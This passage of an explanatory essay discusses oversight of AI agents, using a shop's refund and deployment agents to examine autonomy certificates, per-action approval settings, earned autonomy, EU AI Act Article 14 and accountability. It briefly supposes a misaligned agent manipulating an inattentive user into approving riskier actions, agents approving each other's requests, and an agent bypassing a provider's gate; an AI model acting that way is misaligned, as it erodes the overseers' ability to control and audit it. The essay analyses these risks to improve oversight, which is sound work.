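3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate naming the highest permitted level for that model, its prompts, its tools and the environment it works in. Otherwise, it asks for changes.
4. If the company adds a tool that can edit the discount database, it has to renew the certificate. The body can speed up the process for minor changes.

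The certificate would be part of the agent's digital identity, so other developers and agents could read it. This could help when an organisation combines agents from several companies. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it.

A certificate would show that an agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request. The three researchers list such rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. They also suggest that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A level 4 certificate could therefore give false assurance, just as a nominal approval step can.

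The certification proposal would need evidence that different testers assign the same level to the same agent, that agents stay at that level after release, and that certified agents cause less harm than similar uncertified ones. Without evidence that it reduces harm, certification might only add paperwork, especially for companies that change their prompts or models every few weeks.

### Matching autonomy to risk

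A less formal option is to decide how much human involvement each kind of action needs. Anthropic says that users of Claude's apps can choose to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call "bounded autonomy", to save people's attention for decisions that need their judgement. They would also let an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so the reviewer can consider related changes together.

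For the shop, this might mean allowing edits and tests, requiring approval for releases, and blocking the permanent deletion of records. It is the most practical of the intermediate proposals because existing software supports it. Its weakness is that someone has to classify the actions correctly, or a harmful command may run without approval.

The relevant evidence is therefore the actions the system allowed without asking. Independent reviewers could examine a random sample of these actions and count how many were harmful or hard to reverse. Companies mostly publish tests of their own products. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that each company used its own methods and that nobody independently verified the results, and it suggested that standards bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, maintain shared benchmarks. Outside evaluators have since run attacks against Claude Code's auto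 mode.

### Earning autonomy, with a way back

AutoGen's advice to move from ALWAYS to NEVER is a simple form of earned autonomy. A more careful version would give an agent freedom over one type of action at a time, based on its record, and withdraw that freedom if conditions change.

Suppose the refund agent makes 300 decisions, and a careful independent check finds no errors. As the earlier calculation showed, its error rate is then probably below 1 percent. If a person earning £15 an hour takes two minutes to check a refund, each check costs 50p. At an error rate of 1 percent, even a perfect reviewer saves an average of no more than 1 percent of the refund's value, assuming a mistake loses no more than the refund itself. Checking refunds below £50 would then cost more than it saves, so the shop can let the agent handle them alone. The shop should keep checking £500 refunds, where each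 check could save up to £5 on average.

The record must include only decisions that the current system made and that someone actually checked. Otherwise, an inattentive reviewer could quickly promote a bad agent.

Restoring human approval needs as much planning as removing it. The shop could decide beforehand that one payment to the wrong customer, or any change of model, restores approval for every refund. It also needs people who can still do the job, because restoring the approval gate won't restore supervision if staff have lost their skills or the shop has dismissed them. A realistic test would be to switch the agent off for a day and measure how well people handle the requests.

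### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law falls between these extremes. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight, including the amendments of July 2026. The rule applies only to "high-risk" systems. It requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Organisations that use the systems are called deployers.

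The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to approve every action. It sets a fixed approval rule only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

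A person on the loop could meet these requirements in some settings, but a level 5 agent probably could not, because its user can't reverse an individual decision. An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also says that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they can't override.

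Whether Article 14 applies to an agent depends mainly on what the agent is used for, not on how autonomous it is. Examples of high-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

| Agent | Does Article 14 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sorts job applications for the shop | Very probably |
| Assesses applications for loans | Very probably |
| Controls a safety function in a regulated machine | Probably |
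| Fixes the discount bug and releases the change | Probably not |
| Decides ordinary refunds | Probably not |

Article 14 therefore doesn't require approval for the shop's coding agents to run, even though they could cause considerable financial damage. The amended law also narrows the term "safety component", which is one of the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the term excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or user assistance. The agent that sorts job applications is still high-risk, because it is classified on a different ground.

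Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed the part of the Act that contains it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that form safety components of regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 14 is part of the law but does not yet apply to any agent.

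According to the European Union, lawmakers moved the dates because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The missing standards matter because Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do without establishing whether they realistically can. A standard would partly answer this complaint if it required companies to test their overseers with known errors, rather than just provide a training course and a stop button.

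### Who answers for an action nobody approved?

Suppose the deployment agent releases a faulty fix without human approval and the checkout charges customers twice. Zou and colleagues describe a gap in accountability, because the agent is not formally accountable under existing law and it may be hard to determine whether its developer or its deployer is at fault. They argue that having a human supervisor makes it easier to assign responsibility, because the law can often treat that person as the responsible party.

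This is a real advantage, but it can lead to unfair blame. If the shop's developer had approved the release after forty other prompts, on a screen that didn't mention double charging, the log would show who clicked "accept" but not who could have prevented the mistake. Companies could even keep a nominal approver mainly to have somebody to blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and it seems reasonable for them to share responsibility accordingly.

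*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. This could protect a careful overseer, but it could also protect a provider that told people to verify everything, knowing that no one could do so at the speed the agent works.

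People still make decisions about an agent that runs without an approval step. Somebody gave the deployment agent its password, and somebody decided that releases could go ahead overnight. A sensible starting point is for the shop to answer to its customers, since it chose to run the agent on its checkout and can refund them. If the agent got past a gate that its provider had promised it couldn't bypass, the shop should be able to recover its losses from the provider. This is an argument about who ought to pay, not a statement of current law. Article 14 distinguishes safeguards built in by the provider from those put in place by the deployer, but it doesn't specify who compensates a customer.

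Responsibility is harder to trace when agents approve one another's requests. If the log records only "approved", the shop might not see that the coding agent authorised the release. The shop should record whether each approval came from a person, a rule or a model, and who set the permissions then in force. It should also name someone with the authority to stop the agents and restore the approval gate. After an overnight failure, customers would then have an organisation to claim from, and the shop would know whose decision to examine.
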